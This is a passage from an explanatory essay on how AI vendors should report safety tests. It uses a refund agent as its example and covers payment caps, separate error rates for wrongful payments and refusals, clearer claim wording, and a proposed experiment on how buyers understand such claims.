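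A small shop may get no answers from a large vendor, but it can still limit its losses from wrong refunds by setting a cap in the payment system, where the agent can't change it. With a cap of $50 per refund and $1,000 per day, wrong refunds can't cost the shop more than about $30,000 a month, even if the agent approves every request. This protection doesn't depend on any test of the agent, though the shop should check that the cap works. If the shop owes its customers $4,000 in refunds on a typical day, however, staff will have to handle most of them. The cap also doesn't protect customers whom the agent wrongly refuses or whose addresses it reveals.

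### An accurate version of the claim

The vendor could correct its sales page today without running another test. An accurate description of what it did might read:

> On June 3, 2026, our staff ran 400 scripted English chats on the language model used in Refund Agent 2.1. The model had a sample refund policy but none of the agent's tools. A reply failed if it insulted the customer or promised a refund that the policy ruled out. Two replies failed (0.5%, 95% confidence interval 0.06% to 1.8%). We have not tested whether the agent pays refunds correctly, protects customers' data or resists deliberate attacks.

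Few marketing departments would publish this. The last sentence would lead most buyers to ask why the vendor hasn't tested a refund agent on refunds, and the best response would be to do so. Suppose the vendor hires an outside firm, which invents 600 orders. In 300 of them the shop owes the customer a refund, and in the other 300 it doesn't. The vendor can then make a better claim, which should have these parts:

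| Part | What the vendor could write |
|---|---|
| System and version | Refund Agent 2.1, with its usual instructions, order look-up and refund tool |
| Date | November 9 to 13, 2026 |
| Harms | Paying refunds that the shop doesn't owe, and refusing refunds that it does |
| Conditions | 600 scripted chats in English, one for each invented order, with a trial payment service |
| Result | The agent paid 3 of the 300 refunds it should have refused (1.0%) and refused 12 of the 300 it should have paid (4.0%) |
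| Uncertainty | 95% confidence intervals of 0.2% to 2.9% for wrong payments and 2.1% to 6.9% for wrong refusals, for chats like those in the script |
| Tester | Two employees of an outside firm that the vendor chose and paid |
| Exclusions | Data leaks, hidden instructions in emails, languages other than English, and customers who come back to argue |

The claim gives the two error rates separately because the two kinds of error harm different people. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests a month for refunds it doesn't owe and 5,000 for refunds it does. It could expect about ten wrong payments (up to 29 at the top of the confidence interval) and about 200 wrong refusals (up to 345). The shop's owner might have worried mainly about losing money, but the agent would more often withhold money that belongs to customers. An employer or hospital that buys an agent could similarly overlook errors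 that harm other people if it asked only about the errors that cost it money.

The new claim also shows why pass rates are a poor way to compare vendors. Combining the two results gives 585 passes in 600 chats, or 97.5%, which looks worse than the original 99.5% even though the testing was much better. A buyer who picked the highest score would favor whichever vendor ran the easiest test. Until vendors run the same test on their complete agents, buyers should compare what each vendor tested before comparing scores.

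Eight rows won't fit in an advertisement, but a short version can keep the most important facts:

> In an outside test in November 2026, Refund Agent 2.1 wrongly paid 3 of 300 refunds and wrongly refused 12 of 300. The test did not cover data leaks or deliberate attacks. The full conditions are available to read.

The vendor should leave out only details that wouldn't change a buyer's mind. Few buyers will care that the firm sent two employees, but many would want to know that nobody attacked the agent. The short version can leave the confidence intervals to the full conditions because a specialist can calculate them from the raw counts it gives.

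### Whether better wording corrects misreading

There is little evidence that clearer claims lead to better decisions. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) analyzed 37 publications about how people evaluate these tools. Most of the evaluations focused on whether a tool was usable, and much less on whether it changed how people developed AI. Evaluations of a rewritten safety claim could have the same gap, because buyers might call the claim clear and helpful but still misunderstand the test as badly as before.

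The studies of toolkits and explanations give reasons for doubt. Users did not always heed Fairlearn's warnings, and the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study missed most of the faults even with a printed tutorial. Even experts can misread an accurate sentence, as van der Maden and colleagues did with the Microsoft survey.

Better understanding may not change decisions either. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, the false charts lowered people's confidence in the model but not their ratings of its readiness for deployment. A buyer who reads that nobody tested the refund tool might likewise lose a little confidence in the agent and still buy it.

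The same group's later experiment is more encouraging, because people without ready-made charts gave more correct answers. It involved data scientists and charts, so it may not carry over to purchasing staff and sales claims. But it suggests a buyer could learn more by working with a result than by reading a well-written summary of it. A vendor could provide a simple calculator in which the shop enters its number of chats and sees how many failures to expect. For harms the vendor never tested, the calculator should display "not tested", because a zero or a blank would look like good news.

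AI companies may have their own evidence of how customers understand their products and marketing. In an earlier demand, the FTC asked OpenAI for any research on how well consumers understood its products and for its marketing to business customers, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. Companies test whether advertisements attract customers, and they could add a few questions about what customers believe after reading them.

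An experiment on the refund agent's claim would be fairly cheap. Researchers could recruit 400 people who buy software for their employers, show half of them the original claim and half the accurate one, and ask everyone three things:

- Did the agent pay any refunds during the test?
- About how many of 20,000 similar chats would fail?
- Would you buy the agent, reject it or ask for another test?

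Suppose 60% of readers of the original claim wrongly believe that the agent paid refunds in the test, and better wording would reduce this to 45%. With 200 people in each group, the experiment would have about an 86% chance of detecting the difference. The third question matters most, because wording that corrects people's beliefs without changing what they buy would protect few customers. Researchers should also include a group that sees the accurate claim beside a recognizable certification badge, since the badge might cancel out the effect of the careful wording.

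Publishing the details would be worthwhile even if most readers ignored them, because the others could do much more with them than with the phrase "safety tested". A security specialist could repeat the 600 chats on the next version, a competitor could point out that the agent was never tested on attachments, and a regulator could compare the claim with the vendor's records.
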